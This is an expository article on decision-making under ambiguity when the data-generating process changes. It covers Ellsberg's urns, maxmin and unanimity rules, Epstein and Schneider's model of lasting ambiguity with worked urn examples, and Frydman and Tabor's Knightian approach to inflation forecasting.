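# Ambiguity about structural change in non-stationary environments

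## Why a changing world is harder to learn about than an unknown one

An agent faces ambiguity about structural change when the process behind its data may change and it cannot put one probability distribution on how that process might change. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program, and the process may be a stock market, a disease, a machine or other people's habits. Statisticians call this the data-generating process, and they call an environment non-stationary if the process changes over time. Structural change is a change in the process itself, rather than the ordinary variation in results from a process that stays the same. For example, swapping a fair coin for a bent one is a structural change, while six heads in a row from the same fair coin is ordinary variation.

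Textbook accounts of learning usually start with a process that is fixed but unknown to the agent. Every observation is evidence about the same process, so uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. In a non-stationary environment, old observations may describe a process that no longer exists. How much uncertainty remains, and what kind, depends on what the agent knows about how the process changes.

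### Risk, ambiguity and two ways to choose

Risk is uncertainty that an agent describes with a single probability distribution, as a gambler can at a roulette wheel. Ambiguity is uncertainty for which the agent is not willing to rely on any single distribution. The standard illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion, and urn II holds 50 of each. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the colour bet on. Most of the people Ellsberg informally asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred urn II to urn I whether they were betting on red or black.

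No probability fits both choices. The preference about red implies that red has a chance below one half in urn I, and the preference about black implies the same for black, but the two chances must add up to one. Some people kept their choices even after thinking over the conflict, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice imply that a person acts as though every event had a probability.

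Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explained the pattern by giving the bettor a set of distributions instead of one. This credal set, a term that *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces to the philosopher Isaac Levi, contains every distribution the agent treats as admissible. Under maxmin expected utility, the bettor ranks each option f by its lowest expected utility over the credal set C, min E_p[u(f)], where u is utility and the minimum runs over all p in C. If the bettor admits any share of red between 30 and 70 per cent for urn I, and utility is proportional to money, a bet on either colour is worth $30 from urn I and $50 from urn II, which is Ellsberg's pattern. The ranking depends on the worst expectation, not the worst outcome. Since each of these bets can pay nothing, a bettor who considered only the worst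 outcome would be indifferent among them.

Truman Bewley proposed a rule for the same kind of set that can leave options unranked. In *Knightian decision theory and econometric inferences*, Bewley (2011) describes an agent who gives up the status quo only if the change raises the expected payoff under all the distributions. Applied to any pair of options, this is the unanimity rule, under which one option is better only if it is better under every distribution in the credal set. Red from urn I has a higher expected payoff than red from urn II if the true share is 70 per cent and a lower one if it is 30, so the rule does not rank them. It would rank them if the prize on urn I rose above about $167.

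The same person can use both unanimity and maxmin. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, derive both rules from one credal set. Unanimity yields the preferences that an agent could justify to anyone else. Maxmin completes them, because people have to choose even when their justified preferences don't rank the options. The completion relies on an axiom of caution, under which the agent prefers a certain outcome to an uncertain option unless there is a compelling case for the uncertain one. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this is demanding, and that critics have often thought it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst expectation. One remedy they mention is to apply maxmin to a smaller set than the one used for justified preferences.

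### Why sampling wears ambiguity away when the urn is fixed

Ellsberg expected observations to shrink the set of reasonable distributions. Massimo Marinacci proved a long-run version of this idea in 2002, and *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models* (Marinacci and Massari, 2019) restates and extends his result. An agent holds several priors over the contents of an urn, draws from it repeatedly with replacement, and updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule. The measure of ambiguity about a bet is the gap between its expected utilities under the most and least favourable priors. If every prior gives some weight to the true composition, this gap goes to zero as the draws accumulate.

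In one of their examples, an urn holds three balls, and the agent is sure that either one or two of them are white. One admissible prior gives the two compositions equal weight, and the other gives three quarters to two whites. Before any draw, the chance of white is 1/2 under the first prior and 7/12 under the second. Under both priors, each white ball drawn doubles the odds in favour of two whites and each red ball halves them. The odds under the two priors therefore always differ by a factor of three, but this difference eventually has almost no effect on the forecasts. If the urn does hold two whites, white will typically lead red by about ten after thirty draws, which puts the odds near 1,000 to 1 under the first prior and 3,000 to 1 under the second. Both priors then put nearly all their weight on two whites, and their forecasts for the next draw differ by about 0.0002.

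Ambiguity can fade even when the agent is wrong about the world, as long as one model on the agent's list ends up with a far higher likelihood (the probability it gives to the observations) than the rest. Marinacci and Massari imagine that someone secretly changes the urn so as to produce white, white, red, over and over. An agent who believes in a fixed urn settles on a two-thirds chance of white, and ambiguity fades although the urn has been changing all along. Vanishing ambiguity is therefore poor evidence that the world is stable. If the tampering instead produces white and red in strict alternation, the leading model's advantage keeps falling back to zero, and the two forecasts return to 1/2 and 7/12 after every second draw. Marinacci and Massari also note that many models of stock returns compete and no test has singled out one, so an investor with priors over several of them can stay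 in ambiguity despite a mass of data.

The theorem assumes that observations are free. Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning and Ellsberg's Urns*, charge the agent for sampling, and find that a maxmin agent with enough ambiguity doesn't sample at all and bets on the known urn, whereas an agent with a single even prior always samples at least a little. The maxmin agent judges sampling by its worst case, in which revealing signals are least likely. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Abdellaoui, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, varied the number of draws that subjects saw before betting, and found that more draws moved attitudes towards neutrality. But in an experiment by Nicholls, Romm and Zimper, cited by Epstein and Ji, subjects who saw the results of earlier draws violated Savage's axiom as often as those who did not. *Bayesian learning with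 multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* presents a model consistent with this finding, in which ambiguity can persist after any amount of sampling from one urn. Marinacci's result therefore describes agents who update each prior by Bayes' rule and get their data free, and for whom a fixed unknown is a temporary difficulty.

### A machine whose success rate moves

If a machine succeeds or fails at each attempt and its success rate never changes, using it is equivalent to drawing from an urn whose contents stay the same. If the rate does change, what the agent can learn depends on how closely the changes follow a rule.

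An agent may know the law by which its environment changes. For example, it may know that its success rate is either 0.9 or 0.5 and switches to the other value with probability 0.05 before each attempt. Recent results then indicate which rate probably holds now, and old results lose their value. Two agents who know this law but begin with different opinions about the current rate will converge as they see the same results. Each result shifts their log odds by the same amount, and the chance of a switch shrinks the gap between their log odds by at least a tenth per attempt, so less than one per cent of the gap is left after fifty attempts. Neither agent ever becomes certain of the current rate, though. Even an agent who knew that the rate was 0.9 at the last attempt would put the chance of success at the next one at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88, and no amount of data can raise the forecast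 above that.

In *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026) find the same thing in simulated financial markets. When they draw a parameter once and hold it fixed, the variance of the agent's belief about it goes to zero, by a 1949 theorem of Joseph Doob. When the parameter drifts by a known rule, the agent learns about as much from each new observation as the drift has made out of date, so the variance stays level indefinitely.

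Next, suppose the law is fixed but unknown. A crew resets the machine every Monday, and each week's success rate is an independent draw from one distribution, which nobody has told the agent. The agent can learn this distribution as it would learn the unknown urn, with success rates written on the balls in place of colours, so ambiguity about the law can fade. It fades slowly, because each week yields only one draw of the rate, however often the machine runs. Ten weeks at 1,000 attempts a week give 10,000 results. These would locate a fixed rate to within about 0.005, but if the weekly rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, they locate the average rate only to within about 0.05. Even after many years, the agent has only reached the point where an agent with a known law starts. It knows the odds for next Monday's rate but can't learn the rate itself before Monday.

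In the remaining case, changes of owner, parts from new suppliers and rewritten control software each move the rate at a time and by an amount that no probability law describes in advance. The agent knows only that the rate stays between 0.5 and 0.9. It can still learn the rate during a long run between two changes, and it can learn anything about the machine that stays constant, as in *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007), where part of each urn stays fixed while strangers keep replacing the rest. But it has no premise that connects the record to the next rate, so just after a change its credal set for the chance of success runs from 0.5 to 0.9, whether the change comes in week 1 or week 500. A machine with a fixed law of change could have produced the same 500 weeks of results, so the agent cannot tell from the record alone which kind of machine it has.

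### Renewed uncertainty and renewed ambiguity

Changes in the rate renew the agent's uncertainty in every version of the machine. They don't renew its ambiguity if it knows or has learned the switching law, because it then has a single probability distribution over what comes next. Suppose a maxmin agent is offered two separate bets, one paying $100 if the next attempt succeeds and the other paying $100 if it fails. Just after a change in the lawless machine, the agent values the bets at $50 and $10, a total of $60, even though exactly one of them must pay $100. An agent who knows the switching law and thinks the two rates equally likely at the next attempt values the same bets at $70 and $30, which add up to the full $100. The $40 gap equals the width of the credal set, 0.4, times the $100 payoff, and it returns after each lawless change because the set widens again.

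Whether this difference deserves so much attention is in dispute. Mueller and colleagues call the level variance in their drifting simulator "stationary ambiguity", although a single known law governs the drift, which makes it risk by the definitions used here. Their reasons are practical. They compared two investment policies on an asset whose underlying average return jumps from good to bad partway through. The policy optimised for a fixed return earned more before the jump but adjusted slowly afterwards, because its estimate still gave weight to old returns. The policy optimised for drift cut its position much faster and finished well ahead. Policies optimised for lasting uncertainty also hedged better on real market data, where the researchers did not choose the changes. These results suggest that a single law of change can be enough to make an agent respond quickly, but they don't show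 that a credal set would add nothing, because the losing policies assumed that nothing would change.

Researchers have taken four positions on how an agent should treat change that it cannot describe in advance. Defenders of lasting ambiguity hold that some ambiguity should remain in the agent's credal set however much data it collects, because some features of the world vary in ways the agent cannot learn from past data. Bayesians reply that a single prior over how the world changes is enough, since it can assign probability to drifts, jumps and new regimes and so keep the agent uncertain for as long as it should be. Advocates of robustness worry more about misspecification, where none of the agent's models is true, and look for choices that still do tolerably well when the truth is near the models. Learning theorists who study adversarial settings require no beliefs about change. They seek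 a guaranteed limit on regret, the shortfall of a learner's total reward from a stated benchmark, even when an opponent picks the data.

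## The view that some features vary in ways no one can learn

Epstein and Schneider formalized the case for lasting ambiguity in 2007. They motivate their model with three ways of filling an urn and the bets that seem sensible in each.

### Three ways to fill an urn

Every urn in the example holds five balls, each black or white. One is the coin ball, whose colour depends on the toss of a fair coin that the agent doesn't see. The three cases differ in what the agent knows about the other four balls.

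In the known urn, two of the four non-coin balls are black and two are white. The agent draws one ball at a time and puts it back, so it only has to learn the coin ball's colour.

In the fixed urn, the agent knows only that the four balls include at least one of each colour, so one, two or three may be black. The agent has no odds for these possibilities. The agent again draws with replacement from the same urn.

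With the changing urns, the coin ball keeps its colour throughout, but a new administrator replaces the other four balls before every draw. No administrator knows what the earlier ones put in or what the agent drew. Their only instruction is to include at least one ball of each colour.

Suppose a bet pays $100 if the next ball is black. Before the first draw, the agent has the same information about the fixed urn and the changing urns, so it should be indifferent between them. If it behaves like most of Ellsberg's subjects, it will prefer the known urn to both. Now suppose the first ball drawn is black in each case. Epstein and Schneider find it intuitive to prefer the fixed urn to the changing urns for the next bet on black. The black ball is evidence about four balls that are still in the fixed urn, whereas the next administrator of the changing urns may put in fewer black balls than the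 last one did.

After very many draws with the same results in all three cases, the agent should be indifferent between the known urn and the fixed urn, because it has seen enough draws to know what both contain. It should still rank the changing urns lower, since it has learned nothing about the next administrator.

These thought experiments don't record actual choices, but anyone who shares the intuitions needs something other than a single prior to represent them, as with Ellsberg's urns. Several priors over a fixed composition aren't enough, because Marinacci's result implies that the ambiguity would then fade with sampling even in the changing urns.

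### Priors for what stays fixed, likelihoods for what varies

The model has four ingredients. The parameter θ represents what the agent regards as constant and hopes to learn. A set of priors, M₀, contains the agent's initial beliefs about θ. A set of likelihoods, L, covers everything that varies. Each ℓ in L gives the probability of every observation for every value of θ, and any ℓ in L may govern any draw. A number α, above 0 and at most 1, sets how strict the agent is with explanations that fit the data badly.

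For the changing urns, θ is the colour of the coin ball. M₀ contains one prior, with equal weight on black and white, because the agent knows the coin is fair. If an administrator adds λ black balls, the chance of drawing black is (λ + 1)/5 with a black coin ball and λ/5 with a white one. L contains the likelihoods for λ = 1, 2 and 3 and all averages of them. For the fixed urn, θ is the share of black balls in the whole urn. This share determines the chance of black, so there is only one likelihood, and the ambiguity lies in the priors.

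When the agent looks back over t draws, it considers many theories of how they came about. A theory consists of a prior μ₀ from M₀ and a sequence of likelihoods ℓ₁, …, ℓₜ, one for each draw. With the changing urns, this amounts to a guess at what every administrator put in. Within each theory, the agent updates by Bayes' rule. After the observation sₜ, the weight on each value of θ becomes

μₜ(θ) = ℓₜ(sₜ | θ) μₜ₋₁(θ) / Σ ℓₜ(sₜ | θ′) μₜ₋₁(θ′),

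where the sum runs over all values θ′ of the parameter.

The agent then discards poor theories by a likelihood-ratio test. It calculates the probability that each theory assigns to the whole record, Σ μ₀(θ) ℓ₁(s₁ | θ) ⋯ ℓₜ(sₜ | θ), summed over θ. It keeps a theory only if this probability is at least α times the highest that any theory assigns. If α is 1, only the best-fitting theories remain. When each prior puts all its weight on one parameter value, an α of 0.15 corresponds to a conventional test at the 5 per cent level. The agent retests all theories after every draw, so a discarded theory can return if new results support it. The posteriors from the remaining theories form the set Mₜ.

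For the next observation, the agent combines any surviving posterior with any likelihood:

Pₜ = { Σ μ(θ) ℓ(· | θ) : μ in Mₜ, ℓ in L }.

Pₜ is the agent's credal set for one step ahead, and the agent ranks options by their lowest expected utility over that set (maxmin). If payoffs span several periods, the agent applies the same rule at each step to the sum of its current utility and the discounted value of its future position.

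The test rules out some of the agent's theories about the past but leaves the whole of L in place for the future. Suppose 30 of 50 draws were black. Whatever the colour of the coin ball, this record suggests that more than half of the past administrators put in three black balls. The agent would ignore useful evidence if it gave equal credit to a theory that nearly all of them put in one. But those urns are gone, and the agent knows of nothing that connects one administrator's choice to the next, so it can use what it learns about past urns only to work out the colour of the coin ball.

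### One black draw

The changing urns already fall behind the fixed urn after one draw. Take a threshold of α = 0.1 and suppose the first ball is black. The probability of this result from an urn with λ black balls besides the coin ball is ½ × (λ + 1)/5 + ½ × λ/5 = (2λ + 1)/10, which is 0.3 if λ is 1 and 0.7 if λ is 3. The worst explanation therefore fits 3/7 as well as the best one. This ratio is far above α, so the test discards nothing.

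For a given λ, Bayes' rule now gives a probability of (λ + 1)/(2λ + 1) that the coin ball is black. This is 2/3 if λ is 1 but only 4/7 if λ is 3, because a black ball is weaker evidence about the coin ball if the urn had many other black balls. The agent started with no ambiguity about the coin ball, since it knew the odds were even, but its first observation has created some.

In the fixed urn, the same λ applies to both draws, so the chance of a second black ball is λ/5 + 1/5 × (λ + 1)/(2λ + 1). This chance is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 1/5 + 1/5 × 2/3 = 1/3.

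With the changing urns, λ can differ between draws. In the worst case, the first administrator put in three black balls, so the black draw reveals little about the coin ball, and the next administrator puts in one. The chance of a second black ball is then 1/5 + 1/5 × 4/7 = 11/35. A maxmin agent therefore values the $100 bet at $31.43 with the changing urns and $33.33 with the fixed urn, which matches the intuition. The gap is small because the coin ball is only one of five balls, and one draw reveals little about it in any case.

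### What many draws settle

More data can increase the agent's ambiguity about the coin ball for a while. Epstein and Schneider follow a sample in which the share of black stays at three fifths. After five draws, an agent with α = 0.1 puts the chance that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. If α is 0.001, the range is wider after twenty draws than after five, because a longer record allows more accounts of what the past administrators did. It narrows only when the record is long enough for the test to exclude most of these accounts. In another sample, a run of black balls narrows the range and a single white ball widens it again.

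Without the test, the range would not narrow at this share of black. Suppose the record is again 30 black balls in 50 draws. If the agent imagines that every administrator put in three black balls, each black draw multiplies the odds of a black coin ball by 4/3 and each white draw halves them, so the chance of a black coin ball ends up near 0.005. If it imagines that every administrator put in one, each black draw doubles the odds and each white draw multiplies them by 3/4, so the coin ball is almost certainly black. In the story that fits the record best, the administrators put in three black balls before each black draw and one before each white draw. This makes the record about 20 million times more probable than the first story does and about a billion times more probable than the second, so the test discards both.

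The main theorem of the 2007 paper describes where this process ends. It assumes that θ has finitely many possible values and that four conditions hold:

- The share of each kind of observation settles down in the long run.
- One value, θ*, fits these shares better than any other value when the agent explains each observation by the likelihood in L that makes it most probable.
- At least one prior in M₀ gives θ* positive weight.
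- There is a fixed positive number such that every prior gives θ* either no weight or at least that much.

Under these conditions, all the posteriors that pass the test converge together to certainty about θ*. Beliefs about the next observation converge to L(· | θ*), the full set of likelihoods given that value. Ambiguity about the next observation therefore stays at a constant level even after ambiguity about the parameter disappears.

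Suppose that 60 per cent of the balls drawn from the changing urns are black. Under the most favourable assumption about the administrators, a black coin ball makes each black draw 4/3 times as probable as a white coin ball would, and a white coin ball does the same for white draws. After 100 draws, 60 black and 40 white, the ratio is (4/3)²⁰, or about 315 to 1 in favour of a black coin ball. As the ratio keeps growing, the agent becomes sure that the coin ball is black. But the next administrator may put in anything from one to three black balls, so the chance of drawing black next can still be anywhere from 2/5 to 4/5.

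The following table gives the value of a $100 bet on black for a maxmin agent with α = 0.1 that admits every possible composition.

| | Before any draw | After one black draw | After many draws, 60% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | $50.00 | $52.00 | $60.00 |
| Fixed urn | $30.00 | $33.33 | $60.00 |
| Changing urns | $30.00 | $31.43 | $40.00 |

Epstein and Schneider set out to explain these rankings. The rankings also involve a strong commitment, because in the long run the agent uses the record only to see which colour leads. Shares of 55 and 80 per cent black both lead to a range from 2/5 to 4/5. A share of 80 per cent means that practically every administrator put in three black balls, yet the agent still values the bet at $40, as if the next one might put in only one. Anyone who would pay more is assuming that the administrators have habits in common. The agent doesn't assume this,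 because it knows so little about any of them, and in the model no record can change its mind.

The ambiguity persists because the agent has a set of likelihoods, L, and a stricter test doesn't remove it. If α is 1, the agent has a single belief after one black draw, a 4/7 chance that the coin ball is black, but the probability it assigns to drawing another black ball still ranges from 11/35 to 5/7. A smaller L reduces the ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider allow for an agent that thinks the expected number of black balls an administrator puts in lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The long-run range is 2/5 to 4/5 when ε = 1 and 1/2 to 7/10 when ε = ½. When ε = 0, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian that ends up at exactly 3/5. The agent chooses ε before it sees any data and never revises it.

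The theorem assumes that shares settle down, but the agent need not believe this. *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities* (Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2005) proves a weaker result for a class of imprecise beliefs. Running averages need not converge, but in the long run they stay between a lower and an upper expected value. If the coin ball is black, the share of black draws can therefore keep varying between 2/5 and 4/5 forever. Even if it settles, the urns may still be changing in a way that no finite sample could distinguish from a fixed process.

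The agent's certainty about the coin ball can also be mistaken. A long-run share of 55 per cent black can occur with a white coin ball if the administrators put in 2.75 black balls on average. The agent still becomes sure that the coin ball is black, because a black coin ball fits the draws better when each draw is given its most favourable explanation. It then rules out any chance of black below 2/5, although the true chance at the next draw could be as low as 1/5.

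*De Finetti meets Ellsberg* (Epstein and Seo, 2014) describes a more modest way to learn, for an agent that updates once after seeing a whole sample. Applied to these urns, it treats a black coin ball as a range of chances from 2/5 to 4/5 and a white one as a range from 1/5 to 3/5. The agent averages over each range to get one probability for the sample, then applies Bayes' rule. A share of 55 per cent lies inside both ranges, so both colours keep positive probability however large the sample. If the agent averages uniformly, the two colours end up as likely as they were at the start. The agent then values the bet on black at ½ × $40 + ½ × $20 = $30, the same as before any draw. How much an agent learns about the fixed part of its environment thus depends both on what it regards as fixed and on how it scores its explanations of the past.

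### Who decides what can be learned

The agent starts with the division between θ and L already in place. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they don't explain why an agent tries to learn one feature of its environment and not another. They point out that the Bayesian model also assumes a division, with a single likelihood and nothing that the agent regards as beyond learning. This is a fair reply to Bayesians, but it means that the theorem shows only what an agent should come to believe if it already thinks some features are unlearnable, not that any feature of the world actually is.

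Outside urn examples, the case for a particular division has to come from knowledge of the subject. Epstein and Schneider apply their division to the average return on shares. In Epstein and Seo's example, a government has to decide whether to build a large or a small airport. On each route, a large and a small airline decide whether to enter. Some routes may be profitable for either airline alone but lose money for both if both enter. Game theory then allows at least two outcomes, in which one airline enters and the other stays out, and doesn't predict which will occur.

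The government can learn from results on existing routes how costs and competition affect profits, if these effects are the same everywhere. But those results don't show how the airlines will settle who enters a new route, if nobody understands how this happens and it may happen differently each time. Suppose both outcomes are possible on 40 per cent of routes. Even if the government knew everything about costs and competition, the chance that the small airline enters alone could lie anywhere in a range 0.4 wide. This ambiguity arises because the theory doesn't specify part of what determines the result. The model doesn't address whether the government should look for patterns in how airlines settled earlier routes.

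Epstein and Schneider also acknowledge that the particular form of their model, with θ, M₀, L and α, has no basis in axioms about choice. The axioms they published in 2003 support only their general method of valuing plans step by step at the worst case. Bayesians can rely on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. If an agent assigns probabilities to an endless series of results and thinks that their order makes no difference to the probability of any finite stretch (a property called exchangeability), it behaves exactly as if it were drawing from a fixed urn and had a prior over the contents. Epstein and Schneider had no counterpart to this theorem. They argued instead that their model is a more plausible account of how people think in complicated settings, where nobody can honestly settle on one likelihood.

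Epstein and Schneider credit the idea of using several likelihoods to the statisticians Peter Huber, who outlined a proposal in 1973, and Peter Walley, who developed a related statistical model in 1991. Epstein and Schneider add a connection to a consistent theory of choice over time, which economists need to apply the idea to saving or investment. Work in Walley's tradition has continued separately. De Bock, for example, treats each trial in a series of successes and failures as inherently imprecise, with no exact probability for the agent to discover.

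Epstein and Seo found bets that would reveal whether an agent has more than one likelihood. Suppose an agent faces two of the changing urns and already knows that the coin ball is black. It can toss a fair coin to choose between betting on black and betting on white, both from the same urn. If the prize is $100, this is worth $50 whatever the urn contains. Or it can toss the coin to choose between black from one urn and white from the other. This would also be worth $50 if the agent were sure that the urns were alike. But one urn may be short of black balls and the other short of white, so the worst case is ½ × $40 + ½ × $20 = $30. An agent with a single likelihood would be indifferent between the two options, however many priors it had. The agent's choice could therefore reveal multiple likelihoods, even if data from the urns can never confirm or refute them.

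This agent has the same information about both urns but no information that the urns are the same. De Finetti's theorem assumes exchangeability and a single probability distribution, which together remove that distinction. To show what a model with learning must give up to keep it, Epstein and Seo cite their 2011 theorem about agents that satisfy three conditions: the order of results makes no difference to them, they ignore what could have happened but didn't, and they never want to abandon an earlier plan. Under the kind of maxmin preferences discussed here, only ordinary Bayesian agents satisfy all three conditions, so an agent that worries about differences between urns must violate at least one.

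The 2007 model drops indifference to order, so an agent can value a bet on black then white differently from a bet on white then black. Epstein and Seo consider this sensible if draws follow one another in time, but hard to defend if they all happen at once. *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories* (Epstein and Seo, 2015) extends de Finetti's theorem to agents whose theory includes both common parameters and poorly understood factors that vary from one experiment to the next. This partly supplies the foundation that was missing in 2007.

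### An objection to the test

Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, showed that the likelihood-ratio test can make a cautious agent prefer the more ambiguous of two urns. Each urn contains a black ball, a white ball and a third ball that is black or white. In the known urn, a fair coin toss determined the third ball's color. The agent doesn't know how the third ball in the ambiguous urn was chosen, so it allows for every probability that the ball is black. The agent's α is 4/5. Before any draw, it values a $100 bet on black at $50 from the known urn and $33.33 from the ambiguous one.

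One black ball is then drawn from each urn. In the known urn, the chance that the third ball is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance of drawing black again is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. In the ambiguous urn, a prior that assigns probability v to a black third ball assigns probability (1 + v)/3 to the black draw. The best-fitting prior has v = 1 and assigns the draw 2/3. Other priors pass the test only if they assign it at least 4/5 of that, so v must be at least 3/5. When v is 3/5, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a black third ball to 3/4, so the lowest chance of drawing black again is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12. The agent now values the bet at $58.33 for the ambiguous urn and $55.56 for the known one, although it has seen the same result from both.

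Heyen attributes the switch to the test's preference for extreme priors. A prior that makes the third ball certain to be black explains a black draw best, and an even prior explains it enough worse that the agent discards it. An agent that began with less ambiguity would stay more cautious. If it admitted only probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4, it would value the ambiguous bet at $41.67 before the draw and $52.38 after it, still less than the known bet. The same problem arises with the five-ball urns if α is above 5/7, because the agent would then prefer the fixed urn to the known urn after one black draw.

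In Heyen's example, any α below 3/4 prevents the switch after one draw, and the values that Epstein and Schneider use for their investors are below 0.2. Heyen argues that a low threshold does not remove the problem, because for any positive α the test discards the even prior if the urn is large enough and the run of black draws long enough. But losing the even prior does not necessarily reverse the bet. Suppose α is 0.1, and consider a prior that gives probability 0.1 to all the unknown balls being black and 0.9 to all but one being black. This prior passes the test after any run of black draws, and after a long enough run it assigns a lower probability to another black ball than the even prior does. The objection is therefore strong against strict tests, but for lenient ones it mainly shows that an agent can lose priors it would have good reason to keep.

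Heyen's agents have only one likelihood, so the objection does not affect the source of lasting ambiguity. But the proposed remedies matter for the changing urns. In *A Note on the Belief Dynamics of Epstein and Schneider*, Heyen (2014) suggested either protecting some priors from rejection or dropping the test, and preferred the second. Without the test, the agent would have to exclude priors that are certain from the outset, because no evidence could change them. This works well in the fixed urn, where Bayes' rule alone brings the remaining priors together. In the changing urns with 60 per cent black, it would stop the agent from ever learning the colour of the coin ball. The agent could never rule out that the coin ball was white and that every administrator so far had put in three black balls. Its long-run range for the next draw would therefore widen from 2/5 to 4/5 (with the test) to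 1/5 to 4/5 (without it).

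## The view that true uncertainty comes from unforeseeable structural breaks

Epstein and Schneider don't say why some features of the world should be beyond learning. The economist Roman Frydman and several co-authors give a reason, which they take from Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "true uncertainty" to mean uncertainty that people can't measure with probabilities, and he traced it to change. He argued that profit and loss would not arise if people could foresee every change indefinitely far ahead.

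*The Knightian Uncertainty Hypothesis* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2019) introduced an approach based on this idea, and *Asset Prices Under Knightian Uncertainty* (Frydman, Johansen and colleagues, 2021) uses it to criticise most of the economics of ambiguity. Economists usually represent ambiguity by a set of processes, each of which would run unchanged forever. If one of these is the true process, people can learn which one from enough data, as with the fixed urn. A model in which their ambiguity is permanent therefore assumes that they never learn what they could from their data. The 2021 paper applies this criticism to Epstein and Wang's 1994 model of share prices, among others. In that model, ambiguity can leave the price undetermined within a range. Frydman and colleagues point out that this range would disappear as investors learned which process generated the dividends.

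The complaint holds only if one process governs every date. A fixed set can still produce lasting ambiguity if different members can govern different dates, as the likelihoods for the changing urns do. Frydman's own models contain such a set.

### An inflation model with unannounced shifts

The newest version of the approach, in Frydman and Tabor's *Rational Expectations of Inflation Undergoing Unforeseeable Change* (2025), is about inflation. They call it the Knight–Muth hypothesis, after Knight and after John Muth, who proposed the theory of rational expectations in 1961. Morten Nyboe Tabor explains it step by step in a series of posts, *Rational Expectations Under Knightian Uncertainty*.

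The model starts from the New Keynesian Phillips curve, a standard equation in which inflation depends on the state of the economy and on the inflation that people expect:

πₜ = β Fₜ(πₜ₊₁) + κₜ xₜ

Here πₜ is inflation in period t, and xₜ is the output gap, the distance of output from its trend. Fₜ(πₜ₊₁) is the market's current forecast of next period's inflation, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The pass-through parameter κₜ measures how strongly the output gap affects inflation. The gap follows a known law, xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where ρ is the share of the gap that carries over to the next period and εₜ is a random shock. Because this law is known, uncertainty about the gap is ordinary risk.

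All the unforeseeable change is in κₜ, and Frydman and Tabor make three assumptions about it:

- It shifts only now and then, and stays constant during the regimes in between.
- Each shift takes it to a value that it has not had before.
- Every value lies within one fixed interval of positive numbers, I.

Under the first assumption, if regimes last long enough, an economist can search past data for the dates of the shifts and estimate κ for each regime. In *Muth's Hypothesis Under Knightian Uncertainty*, an earlier version with different shifting parameters, Frydman and Tabor (2022) searched for such shifts in US inflation since 1969. They estimate that about half of any departure of inflation from its usual level carried over into the next quarter from 1975 to early 2020, and practically all of it did in 2021.

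The second assumption is meant to make the future unknowable, but new values are neither sufficient nor necessary for that. Estimates of past values can't reveal the next one if it is always different. Still, Tabor points out that if each regime's value were a random draw from a fixed distribution, people could learn that distribution, as with the machine reset every Monday. In the changing urns, compositions must recur, and the ambiguity still lasts. The change in κ is unforeseeable because no probability law gives the dates and sizes of the shifts, so the model would lose little if κ sometimes returned to an old value.

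Tabor also limits what "unforeseeable" means. People can foresee that a pandemic or a new technology might alter the economy, and they can put probabilities on it. But Tabor argues that these probabilities are guesses, because no analysis of past data could show when the change will come or what it will do.

The third assumption bounds the ignorance. Because κ is always positive, a stronger economy raises inflation in every regime. The possible distributions for future inflation form a limited set because κ stays within I, and Tabor identifies the result with Epstein and Schneider's lasting ambiguity.

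### Why the usual rational forecast can fail

Under rational expectations, economists assume that people forecast with the model's own conditional expectation, the average outcome given everything known today. In a stable world, no other forecast has a smaller mean squared error. In *Unpredictability in economic analysis, econometric modeling and forecasting*, Hendry and Mizon (2014) argue that unanticipated shifts remove this guarantee.

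Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, restates the argument by distinguishing three reasons why an outcome can be unpredictable. It may be an ordinary draw from a known distribution, it may be a rare extreme draw from a distribution with fat tails, or the distribution itself may have moved. During the 2008 financial crisis, investment managers complained of repeated events many standard deviations from past behaviour. Several independent extreme draws in the same direction would be very unlikely, but such results are to be expected if the mean has moved, which Hendry calls a location shift.

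Suppose a quantity varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean then jumps to 2 without warning. A forecaster who knew the original process always predicts 0, with a mean squared error of 1 before the jump and 1 + 2² = 5 from then on. A rival who repeats the last observation has an error of 2 before the jump, 6 at the jump and 2 afterwards. Neither foresees the jump, but the rival does better after it without understanding the process. The first forecaster also keeps missing in the same direction. Hendry shows the same fault in forecasts of US output, which kept pointing upwards during the Great Recession while output fell.

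Hendry concludes that the theorem about conditional expectations is false in real-world settings, though it would be more exact to say that people can't use it there. The mean of next period's distribution is still the best forecast, but after an unforeseeable shift nobody can work out that distribution from past data.

Hendry makes the same objection to the law of iterated expectations, under which today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast. The law holds only if both forecasts use the same distribution. Economists rely on it to solve equations such as the Phillips curve, where inflation depends on a forecast of inflation that depends on a later forecast.

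### Any forecast inside the range

Muth proposed that people's expectations are essentially the predictions of the relevant economic theory, though he didn't mean that business people solve equations. He wanted expectations to be consistent with the model. If people in a model expect prices that bear no relation to the prices it produces, they make obvious mistakes and never notice. Robert Lucas later used this argument to persuade most macroeconomists.

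Frydman and Tabor keep this requirement but change what counts as the model's prediction. Because nobody can know the future values of κ, the model predicts only a range for inflation, and any forecast within that range is consistent with the model.

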